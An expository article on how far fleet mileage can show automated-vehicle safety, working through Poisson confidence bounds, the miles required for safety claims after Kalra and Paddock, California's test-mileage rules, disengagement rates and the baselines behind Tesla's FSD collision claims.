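# Fleet mileage as evidence of automated-vehicle safety and of how often new conditions arise

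## Miles, events and rates

Automated vehicles are cars, vans and trucks in which software does some or all of the driving. The companies that run fleets of them on public roads log every mile, and both companies and regulators cite the total as evidence of safety. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in American cities, announced in *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) that its cars had passed one million miles with nobody behind the wheel. By June 2026, Waymo put the total at 271.3 million. Waymo acknowledged in the 2023 announcement that the number "is not a meaningful measure of progress, without context", and most of the missing context is statistical.

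A fleet's mileage log can be used to estimate how often harm occurs, measured in crashes, injuries or deaths per mile, and how often the fleet still meets a novel condition, meaning a type of situation not yet in the log. Analysts have to define and count the harm for the first estimate and decide how to sort situations into types for the second, which depends on how finely they sort. A ladder in the road is a novel condition if the log's only similar entry is "sofa in road", but not if both objects are classed as "debris".

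How often a fleet meets new conditions also doesn't determine how safe it is. A fleet might meet something new every week and handle all of it well, while another might crash repeatedly in the same way at the same sort of junction without meeting anything new.

### Exposure and event rates

Exposure is the amount of driving during which an event could have happened. Miles are the usual unit, though hours or trips would also work. The event rate is the number of events of a stated kind divided by the exposure.

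The observed rate depends on the kind of event counted. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, or 8.5 per million miles. These figures come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, which contains the best-known calculation in this field. Seven of the crashes were too minor to warrant a report to the Department of Motor Vehicles, and excluding them lowers the rate to 3.1. Two crashes involved an injury, or 1.5 per million miles, and nobody died, so the observed death rate was zero.

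Nearly all of those were supervised miles, in which the system drove while a human watched and could take over. Driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles, have no human at the wheel. A rate from supervised driving describes the software and its supervisor together, and the supervisor may have prevented some incidents by braking.

The usual scale of automation comes from the standards body SAE International and runs from level 0, where the human does everything, to level 5, where the vehicle can drive itself anywhere at any time. Robert (2019), in *Are Automated Vehicles Safer than Manually Driven Cars?*, describes a level 2 vehicle as needing constant supervision, a level 3 vehicle as needing much less but still relying on a driver to step in, and a level 4 vehicle as having no driver but working only under certain conditions. Miles driven by a level 4 system are still supervised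 miles when a developer tests it with an operator aboard, so the level alone does not determine the kind of mile.

A system's operating domain is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it. Standards documents call this the "operational design domain", and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from SAE. Standardland's *ODD* entry gives two examples of narrow domains, a feature that works only in slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather and a vehicle that keeps to a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must detect when it is no longer within its domain, and then either hand control to a human driver or bring itself to a state of minimum risk.

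A rate calculated from fleet mileage applies to the roads and conditions in which the fleet drove. A million incident-free miles in daylight at 25 mph are very weak evidence about driving on a freeway at night.

### The Poisson model

Google's cars had no deaths in 1.3 million miles, and nobody should conclude that their true death rate was zero. Getting from a count to the rate behind it takes some model of how counts scatter by chance. For rare events the standard choice is the Poisson distribution, which needs only one input:

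expected count = rate × miles

From this follows the probability of seeing nothing at all:

probability of no event = exp(−rate × miles)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula is repeated multiplication in disguise. If the chance of an event in any single mile is a small number r, the chance of getting through that mile is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n miles in a row is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. For small r that is almost exactly exp(−r × n). (Kalra and Paddock use the multiplied version for records with no events, and the Poisson distribution where there are events to count.) More generally, if the expected count is m, the probability of exactly k events is exp(−m) × m^k / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

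A fleet whose true rate is 2 injury crashes per million miles has an expected count of 2 over one million miles. The probability of no injury crash is exp(−2), or 13.5%. The probability is 27% for one crash, 27% for two, 18% for three, and 14% for four or more. Among equally safe fleets with this rate and mileage, about one in seven would therefore have no injury crashes, and about one in seven would have at least double the expected count.

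The model assumes that the rate stays constant over the miles in question and that events are independent, so one crash does not change the likelihood of another. Neither assumption fully holds in real driving.

Fatality rates vary by month and by state. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that deaths per 100 million miles ranged from 1.03 in February to 1.19 in August. State rates ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Rhode Island's rate is based on only 37 deaths, so chance explains some of the spread between states, but far from all of it.

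The total count can still follow a Poisson distribution despite this kind of variation. Suppose a fleet drives half a million miles in a town where its rate is 1 injury crash per million miles, and half a million in a town where its rate is 3. The total then follows a Poisson distribution with an expected count of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. But the average rate of 2 per million miles may not apply to a different mix of driving. If the whole fleet moves to the second town, its rate is 3. A software update can also make the average inaccurate, even if the cars keep driving in the same places.

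In an unchanging domain, the expected number of novel conditions per further mile (the novelty rate) falls as the record grows, because a type of situation can be new only once. Estimating it therefore requires methods that do not assume a constant rate.

Independence fails most obviously when one counts people, because two passengers hurt in the same car are not two independent events. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths in 36,297 fatal crashes that year, and 2.42 million people injured in about 1.7 million crashes. If every injury crash hurt exactly two people and a fleet were expected to have two such crashes, the expected number of injured people would be four. Using 4 in the formula gives a 1.8% chance that nobody is hurt, but the correct figure is 13.5%, the chance of no crashes when two are expected. The simplest fix is to count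 crashes instead of casualties.

Cars in a fleet commonly run the same software, which is another source of dependence between crashes and a harder one to correct for. A fault that causes one crash could cause another, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately. If crashes cluster in this way, counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts, and conclusions drawn from the model will be too confident.

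### What an upper confidence bound means

Suppose a fleet has driven a million miles with no injury crash. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. One way to bound the true rate is to find the rate at which a record this clean would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting exp(−rate × 1,000,000) equal to 0.05 gives 3.0 injury crashes per million miles, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. At any higher rate, a clean million miles would be even less likely. If the fleet had one injury crash in the million miles, the bound would be 4.7, the rate at which one or fewer crashes would have a 5% chance of occurring.

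The 95% confidence level is a choice. With the same record of no events, the upper bound on the expected number of events is 0.7 at 50% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Kalra and Paddock note that 95% and 99% are widely used but that the automotive industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, so a bound quoted without its confidence level is close to meaningless.

The 95% describes the method. If many fleets each drove their miles and calculated a bound this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate of the fleet concerned, provided the model's assumptions held. As Kalra and Paddock explain, the bound is random only until the data are in. After that it is a fixed number, and the true rate either lies below it or does not. The 95% is therefore not the probability that this particular fleet's rate is below 3.0, and it is even further from being the probability that the system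 is safe.

Suppose 100 fleets each drive a million miles, and 90 of them have a true rate of 4 injury crashes per million miles while the other 10 have a true rate of 1. The chance of having no injury crashes is exp(−4) for each of the 90 worse fleets and exp(−1) for each of the 10 better ones, so on average 1.65 of the worse fleets and 3.68 of the better ones will have a clean record. Each fleet with a clean record can truthfully report a 95% upper bound of 3.0 injury crashes per million miles. But about 31% of these fleets, on average, have a true rate of 4, so the probability that the bound holds for a fleet with a clean record is about 69%.

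The method still works as intended, since more than 98% of the bounds across all 100 fleets are correct. The incorrect bounds all belong to fleets with perfect records, which are the ones most likely to publicize their results. To calculate a probability about one particular system from its record, one must know or assume something about that system before counting the miles, such as the 90-to-10 split in the example.

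To call the system safe, one also needs a benchmark, the human event rate, to compare with the fleet's rate. A bound of 3.0 injury crashes per million miles might be excellent or very poor, depending on how often human drivers have injury crashes under the same conditions.

### American death and injury rates

The latest full year for which NHTSA has published both death and injury rates is 2024. The table shows those rates next to the 2013 figures that Kalra and Paddock used, along with newer estimates that cover only deaths. The 2024 crash rate is NHTSA's 6.18 million police-reported crashes divided by its 3,294 billion vehicle miles.

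| Rate per 100 million miles | Deaths | Reported injuries | Police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (Kalra and Paddock) | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| 2024 (NHTSA) | 1.19 | 74 | 188 |
| 2025 (NHTSA, estimate) | 1.10 | – | – |
| January–June 2026 (NHTSA, estimate) | 1.02 | – | – |

The 2026 figure, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is preliminary and probably lower than the full-year rate will be, since the rate tends to be lower in the first half of the year than in the second (in 2025 it was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year). Older figures also differ slightly between sources. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* for the first half of 2025 gives 1.10 for 2013, where Kalra and Paddock had 1.09. Between 2013 and 2026, the death rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and then fell. These changes are too small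 to alter the order of magnitude of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

NHTSA changed the survey behind its injury estimates in 2016 and warns against comparing the two series, so the drop from 77 to 74 in the injury column may not be a real improvement. Some injuries also go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter do, which would put the 2013 rate nearer 103. The death count is much more reliable, because NHTSA takes a census of fatal crashes and includes anyone who dies within 30 days.

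The death rate is the hardest rate to measure for a fleet. Average American driving produces about 188 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 15% either way, but only 1.2 deaths. At that same true death rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles has a 30% chance of no deaths, a 36% chance of one and a 22% chance of two. This is why, as Robert points out, one or two deaths can greatly change a small fleet's record.

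## How many miles a safety claim needs

Kalra and Paddock recount that Blanco and colleagues compared Google's test cars with human drivers and found signs that the test cars had fewer crashes with only property damage. But in 2016 the cars' 1.3 million miles were too few to show whether they also caused fewer injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated how many miles would be enough. The number depends on whether the aim is to show that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human benchmark, to estimate the rate to within 20%, or to show that it is lower than the benchmark by a given margin.

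### Driving without an event

It takes the fewest miles to show that a rate is no higher than the benchmark, provided that nothing happens during the drive. The formula is the one behind the upper confidence bound, with the benchmark as the rate and the miles as the unknown:

miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and at 95% confidence −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The formula gives 275 million miles for the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles for the reported injury rate of 77 per 100 million, and 1.6 million miles for the police-reported crash rate of 190 per 100 million.

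The 3 is the number of deaths that human drivers would average over the same distance. A record with no deaths counts as evidence at the 95% level only when that average is at least about three. At 50% confidence, an average of 0.7 is enough and the requirement drops to 64 million miles, while at 99% it rises to 423 million. Using newer death rates changes the requirement less, to 252 million miles with the 2024 rate and 294 million with the preliminary rate for the first half of 2026.

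Kalra and Paddock present the 275 million miles as a lower bound, since no real fleet is perfect. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over that distance and have only a 9% chance of none. Even with 80% fewer deaths per mile, the chance of none would be only 55%.

### After a death

If a death occurs during the drive, the safety claim needs more miles. The 3 in the formula becomes m, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of deaths given the number observed. For one death, m solves exp(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, so m is 4.74. Dividing m by the benchmark rate gives 435 million miles.

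| Deaths observed | Expected count m | Miles needed at 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

The first death adds 160 million miles to the mileage required, and the second adds 142 million. Each further death adds less, with the increase approaching 92 million miles, the average distance between deaths in human driving.

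Each row is valid only if somebody chose the mileage in advance. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles, extends the test to 435 million if anyone dies, and extends it again to 578 million if a second person dies. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers then has three chances to pass, so its probability of passing is 9.4%, nearly double the nominal 5%. A company that waits for a good moment to publish its record creates the same problem, and outsiders can't correct for it as easily because they don't know which other moments the company considered.

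### Estimating the rate to within 20%

An upper bound equal to the human benchmark doesn't show whether the fleet is slightly safer or ten times safer. Estimating the fleet's actual event rate takes many more miles, because a fair number of events must occur first.

In the Poisson model, the standard deviation of a count (the typical size of its chance variation) is the square root of the expected count. A fleet that averages 100 events will typically land within about 10 of that number, an error of 10%, and one that averages 10,000 will typically land within about 100, an error of 1%. This leads to two formulas:

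events needed = (z / precision)²

miles = events needed / rate

Here z is the number of standard deviations for the chosen confidence level, which is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 8.8 billion miles to produce 96 deaths. Halving the margin of error quadruples the miles needed, to 35 billion for 10% and 141 billion for 5%.

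The estimate takes 96 events, whether they are deaths, injuries or dented bumpers, so the rarest events take the most miles to measure. A safer fleet also takes more miles to measure. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 44 billion miles. But hardly any decision needs that precision. If the human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it makes little difference to a regulator whether the fleet's rate is 0.2 or 0.3.

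### Showing an improvement

A test of whether a fleet is safer than human drivers can go wrong in two ways. A fleet that is no safer might pass through luck, and the 95% confidence level limits the chance of this to 5%. A safer fleet might also fail through bad luck, and the test's power is the probability that such a fleet passes. Kalra and Paddock note that failing a safer fleet is a serious error too, since it could delay a technology that would save lives.

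The formula for the miles compares a gap with the chance variation around it. Over n miles, the expected number of deaths at the human rate exceeds the expected number at the fleet's rate by (human rate − fleet rate) × n. The fleet's own count has a standard deviation of √(fleet rate × n). For 95% confidence the gap must be 1.645 standard deviations wide (the test is one-sided, hence 1.645 and not 1.96), and for 80% power it must be wider by another 0.842. Solving for n gives:

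miles = fleet rate × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (human rate − fleet rate))²

If the fleet's death rate is 0.872 per 100 million miles, 20% below the human rate of 1.09, it must drive 11.3 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. Over that distance the fleet would average 99 deaths, and human drivers would average 124. Accepting a 50% chance lowers the requirement to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that really is 20% safer would then fail the test half the time.

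Halving the size of a safety improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed to demonstrate it. Demonstrating a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
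| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the benchmark, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### Where the approximation fails

The formulas for precision and improvement replace the Poisson distribution with a normal distribution. Kalra and Paddock state that this requires more than 30 expected events. The 20% example meets this condition, with 99 expected deaths. But the expected count falls quickly as the assumed improvement grows, and for improvements above about 31%, the formula's answer implies fewer than 30 events. This is true of injuries and crashes as well as deaths, because the benchmark cancels out of the count. The published curves still extend to improvements of 90%.

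The improvements that companies now claim are large. Waymo (2026) reports that its vehicles have 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same conditions, and 92% fewer with a serious or fatal injury.

For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, or 0.218 per 100 million, the improvement formula gives 177 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average 1.9 deaths and the fleet 0.39. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 14% chance of no deaths in 177 million miles, so even a perfect record would fall short of 95% confidence. The formula is meant to give 80% power, but the real power at that mileage is zero. The approximate upper bound is similarly misleading. It is the count plus a multiple of the count's square root, so with no deaths it is zero, even after a single mile.

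An exact test uses the Poisson probabilities directly. Anyone planning one can start from the table of deaths and miles above and ask how often a fleet with 80% fewer deaths would pass each row:

- With no deaths allowed, the test takes 275 million miles. The fleet averages 0.60 deaths and passes 55% of the time.
- With one death allowed, it takes 435 million miles. The fleet averages 0.95 deaths and passes 75% of the time.
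- With two deaths allowed, it takes 578 million miles. The fleet averages 1.26 deaths and passes 87% of the time.

The shortest test with at least 80% power is therefore about 580 million miles, more than three times the approximate figure. Stopping somewhere between 435 and 578 million miles would give less power than stopping at 435 million, because the limit would still be one death but the extra miles would make a second death more likely.

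| True reduction in deaths per mile | Approximate formula | Exact test | Most deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | 121 |
| 50% | 1.13 billion | 1.78 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

The correction is small for Kalra and Paddock's main example, where the exact figure is 14% higher, but for a 90% reduction the exact figure is more than six times higher. However safe it is, a fleet needs at least 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

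### Earlier and stricter versions

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about software in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that testing would take far too long to establish the very low failure rates that such software needs. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the first formula above, 95% confidence in that target requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

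Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a period of safe operation should change existing beliefs. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls their example of commercial aircraft. The hours flown before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had, and the other evidence was too weak to justify the claims alone.

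Showing that automated vehicles match human drivers is far easier. The 275 million miles required would take about 9 million hours at an average of 30 mph, which a large fleet can drive. That is roughly 1/300 of the 3 billion hours required for the aviation target.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, applied the aviation figure to cars. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They put the human death rate at one per million hours and the average speed at 30 mph, so that a million hours is 30 million miles. They then assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, which raises the figure to 30 billion miles. (They added that any change to the planning software would restart the count.)

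Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' figure of 30 million miles is much lower than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million for two reasons. First, they assume a human rate of one death per million hours, which at 30 mph is 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about three times the actual American rate. Second, their figure is the distance over which one death is expected at the human rate, while Kalra and Paddock's is the distance over which three are. A fleet that only matched the assumed human rate would have a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove only that this chance is at least 13.5%, and say that more than a million hours would be necessary. At 95% confidence, their assumptions imply 90 million miles for parity and 90 billion for the stricter target.

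The thousandfold improvement is the researchers' guess, based on air bags and aviation standards, about what the public will accept. They were also arguing for an alternative, a formal model of safe driving decisions of their own design. None of this affects the arithmetic, but somebody who would accept a tenfold improvement needs only 300 million miles instead of 30 billion.

### California's minimum test mileage

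Regulators also set mileage requirements, and the formula shows how much evidence of safety those miles can provide. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules on April 28, 2026, some of which took effect immediately. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker of an ordinary car to drive 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver aboard before applying to test without one. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 driverless miles before the company can apply to deploy driverless cars commercially. Each minimum is 500,000 miles for heavy trucks and 10,000 miles for vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph.

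The table shows the 95% upper bound after each minimum if no event of the stated kind occurs. The multiples use the 2024 American averages for all vehicles, although trucks and slow shuttles would need their own benchmarks.

| Miles without an event | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Multiple of human crash rate | Multiple of human injury rate | Multiple of human death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
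| 10,000 | 30,000 | 159 | 405 | 25,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,990 | 32 | 81 | 5,000 |
| 500,000 | 599 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 500 |

A car that completes 50,000 miles without a crash could therefore still have a crash rate 32 times the human average. An average human driver has a 91% chance of covering that distance without a police-reported crash, and a driver who crashes ten times as often has a 39% chance. The two phases total 100,000 miles, but they can't be combined to bound the crash rate of driverless operation because the first 50,000 miles are supervised. Waymo's fleet now covers 50,000 miles in about two hours.

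The DMV treats the minimum mileage as one requirement among several, not as proof of safety. The rules don't require the miles to be free of crashes. Companies must report their collisions, system failures and hard braking, and must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV then decides, but the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", as the law firm Covington points out in *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Driving 50,000 miles without a given kind of event supports the claim that it happens less than once per 16,700 miles. That is useful for assessing system failures and hard braking, but not injuries.

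The DMV also requires new test miles when a company changes certain conditions of its permit. For an ordinary car the minimum is 25,000 miles, which supports a bound twice as high as 50,000 miles would. The rules may change. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test trucks in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

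### Larger fleets and proof before release

Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any known test fleet at the time (Google had 55). Driving day and night at 25 mph, these cars would cover 21.9 million miles a year. At that rate, 275 million miles would take 12.5 years, 8.8 billion would take 400 years and 11.3 billion would take more than 500.

These durations are out of date. Waymo reported in March 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, about ten times the pace of the imagined fleet. At 4 million miles a week, driving 275 million miles takes 16 months. The exact test needs 578 million miles to show an 80% reduction in deaths, which would take less than three years, but showing a 20% reduction would still take more than 60 years. Whether a large fleet can show that it reduces deaths therefore depends mostly on how much safer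 it is. If the fleet has 80% fewer injuries per mile, the exact test needs only 8.2 million miles to show it, or about two weeks of Waymo's driving. The true figure is somewhat higher because injuries in the same crash are not independent.

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles by June 2026 is close to the often-cited 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, raised the objection about fleet size on the mailing list where Strigini had posted. Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" and calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test-driving could justify mass operation before it began. A fleet of 100,000 cars is already in mass operation. He compared the problem to certifying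 an airliner. Statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but the regulator has to judge whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions that kill many people before anyone fixes the design.

Strigini is right about the calculation's purpose, since Kalra and Paddock themselves call the task impossible "prior to releasing" the cars. Waymo's growth hasn't solved that problem, because most of its miles came after it had begun carrying the public. But a regulator can also allow a fleet to be released in stages, and Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that adapt as evidence comes in. The case for stages is stronger than their mileage figures suggest, because it takes far fewer miles to detect a very dangerous fleet than to show that a safe one is safe. Three deaths within 75 million miles would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a fleet is deadlier than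 human drivers. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers has a 99% chance of reaching three deaths in that distance, but one three times as deadly has only a 44% chance. A moderately dangerous fleet could therefore well go unnoticed for longer, and this method would detect either fleet only after people had died.

### A weaker claim and other objections

Kalra and Paddock mention one way to reduce the required mileage, a non-inferiority test, in which the company has to show only that its fleet is not worse than human drivers by more than a small tolerance. If the tolerance is 20% and the fleet is in fact 20% safer, an exact test with 80% power takes about 3.6 billion miles, compared with 12.9 billion to show that the fleet is safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the requirement drops from 578 million miles to 363 million. The reduction is large only when the fleet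 is close to human performance, and a fleet that passes could still be somewhat more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

Other uncertainties make the published figures too low. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as a known number, although it comes from a single year, misses unreported injuries and crashes, and changes over time (the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013). It also includes motorcycles, whose death rate was about 20 times the average, so excluding them would lower the benchmark and raise the mileage needed. Kalra and Paddock recommend a test that treats both the human and automated-vehicle rates as uncertain. For deaths, chance error in the human rate matters far less than the choice of which human drivers to compare with, since a national count of about 39,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.5%.

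The website Driverless Future rejects the whole approach, calling the claim that cars need hundreds of millions of miles "full of flaws", but its objections vary considerably in strength. One is that Kalra and Paddock should count fatal crashes instead of deaths. This is correct, because deaths in the same crash are not independent, as explained earlier, but the change only raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 291 million on the site's 2015 figures. Another objection is that hours or intersections would measure exposure better than miles. They might well make comparisons fairer, but a fleet without deaths would still have to drive until human drivers would have averaged three deaths.

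The site also argues that average human driving is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. If so, fleets need more miles. Halving the acceptable death rate doubles the miles needed from 275 million to 550 million.

A more serious objection is that minor and fatal crashes are correlated. Driverless Future says it is hard to imagine a car that has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers but more fatal ones, and a few million miles are enough to bound injury rates. This could greatly reduce the mileage needed for a claim about fatal crashes, but only with evidence of how injuries and deaths are related in automated driving, which may differ from human driving.

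The site's last objection is to the assumption that the rate is constant. When one car crashes, the developer can correct the fault in every car, so the rate should fall over time. The developer can also ground all the cars if the rate turns out to be too high. If the rate does fall, a mileage total would understate how safe the current software is. But updates can also introduce new faults, in which case the total would overstate it, and the total alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

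## Which miles and which events to count

The company that publishes an event rate usually decides which miles and events to count. Waymo's vehicles drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its software steering, but they were supposed to watch the road the whole time. The two totals support different claims, as do counts of scrapes and serious injuries.

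### Kinds of miles

Driverless miles are direct evidence of the system's own crash rate in the domain where it drove. Other kinds of miles are cheaper or less risky to collect, but they support narrower claims.

| Kind of mile | Who can prevent a crash | What the miles can support |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless | The system | The system's crash rate in its domain |
| Supervised by a test driver | The system and a trained employee | The crash rate of the two together |
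| Supervised by a customer | The system and an owner who chooses when to use it | The crash rate of owners while they use it |
| Run silently while a human drives | The human | How often the software's plan differed from what the human did |
| Simulated | The system, on a virtual road | How the software handles the situations that engineers chose |

On supervised miles, leaving aside crashes that neither the system nor the supervisor could have prevented:

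supervised crash rate = rate of dangerous errors × share of errors the supervisor misses

Suppose that every 20,000 miles, one system makes an error that would cause a crash if no one intervened, and its supervisors catch 99% of these errors. Another system makes such an error every 200,000 miles, but its supervisors have grown used to its reliability and catch only 90%. Both fleets crash once per 2 million supervised miles, even though the first would crash ten times as often as the second without supervisors.

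When software runs silently, it plans manoeuvres but doesn't control the car, so its mistakes can't cause a crash and nobody finds out how other drivers would have reacted. In simulation, the failure rate depends on how many hard situations the engineers include. To convert that rate into a crash rate on real roads, they need to know how often each situation occurs there and how faithfully the simulator reproduces it.

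Silent and supervised miles can be nearly as useful as driverless ones for estimating how often new conditions arise, because who is driving doesn't affect whether there is a ladder in the road. But if customers switch the system off in snow and the log covers only the miles with it on, the log will underrepresent snow.

### Takeovers per mile

For years, California required companies testing with a driver aboard to report disengagements, the occasions when the technology failed or the driver took over for safety. Outsiders used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

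A ranking by miles between takeovers depends heavily on how cautious the test drivers are. Suppose company A tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt. They take over every 1,000 miles, and 1 takeover in 100 prevents a crash. Company B tells its drivers to wait, so they take over every 10,000 miles, and 1 takeover in 5 prevents a crash. B ranks higher because it drives ten times as far between takeovers, but without a driver its system would crash every 50,000 miles, compared with every 100,000 for A's. B could improve its ranking further by testing on emptier roads or by discouraging takeovers, which would make its tests more dangerous.

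Takeovers are still useful to engineers, who can study each one for a fault in the software. Reuters (2026) reports that Tesla displays miles between interventions on large screens in a Utah office where staff label driving videos, and that one former employee said the figure went up and down.

A falling takeover rate may mean that the software has improved or that drivers have become complacent. Collision counts can help distinguish the two. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval of its driving software, reports fewer disengagements alongside a 40% to 43% drop in severe collisions per mile on each class of non-highway road from 2024 to 2025. Unlike the drop in disengagements alone, the drop in collisions is evidence that the drivers and software together became safer.

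### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla calls the software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and classes it as a level 2 system. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a vendor's blog post from around July 2026, gives the latest total as 12 billion miles, but it is a weak source. Electrek reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had earlier indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough and later raised the target to 10 billion. No number of supervised miles could on its own establish how often the cars would crash without supervision.

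On its product page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla claims "7x fewer major and minor collisions" and five times fewer off the highway. Tesla counts a collision as major if it fires an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner. A minor collision fires none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, whoever was to blame.

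The count behind the claim covers only part of the total mileage. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles. Internet Info Agency (2026) lists Tesla's figures for the groups with which it compares FSD:

| Group | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
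|---|---|---|
| FSD | 5.3 million | – |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.18 million | 2.4 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 860,000 | 6.2 times |
| Average US vehicle, as estimated by Tesla | 660,000 | 8.0 times |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Most Teslas without them are early models, which the company treats as representative of the older cars on American roads.

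### The comparison with the average vehicle

The largest ratio in the table has the weakest basis. Tesla estimated the US average from the national total of vehicle miles and the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes. That sample covers police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and many of these are too mild to deploy an airbag.

Reuters asked Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, to repeat the comparison using airbag crashes for both groups. At the time, Tesla claimed that its cars went ten times as far between crashes, a figure that included miles on Autopilot, its simpler highway system. Benedetti's analysis reduced the advantage to about three times. Tesla has since removed the Autopilot miles but kept the tow-away baseline. If the same threefold correction applies to the newer figures, the average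 US vehicle would have an airbag crash about every 2 million miles. That would be close to the figure for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and would reduce FSD's advantage from 8 times to about 2.7.

Tesla defends its use of the tow-away sample by saying that it comes closest in severity to Tesla's own major collisions. The main alternative was a broader sample of police-reported crashes, about 72% of which involved only property damage. This is a good reason to reject the broader sample, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used every tow-away crash when, as Reuters found, the same federal data show which ones involved airbag deployments.

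Tesla had no national count of minor collisions, so it assumed that the average vehicle has the same ratio of minor to major collisions as a manually driven Tesla. It used its own fleet in a similar way to split the US average between highway and other roads. An inflated national rate for major collisions therefore inflates the other national rates by the same factor.

Some features of Tesla's method also bias the comparison against Tesla. The national mileage includes trucks and motorcycles, but the crash sample leaves out crashes in which no passenger vehicle needed towing, so the average vehicle looks somewhat safer than it is. Tesla's definition of a major collision includes some crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fires. Neither effect is likely to offset a factor of three.

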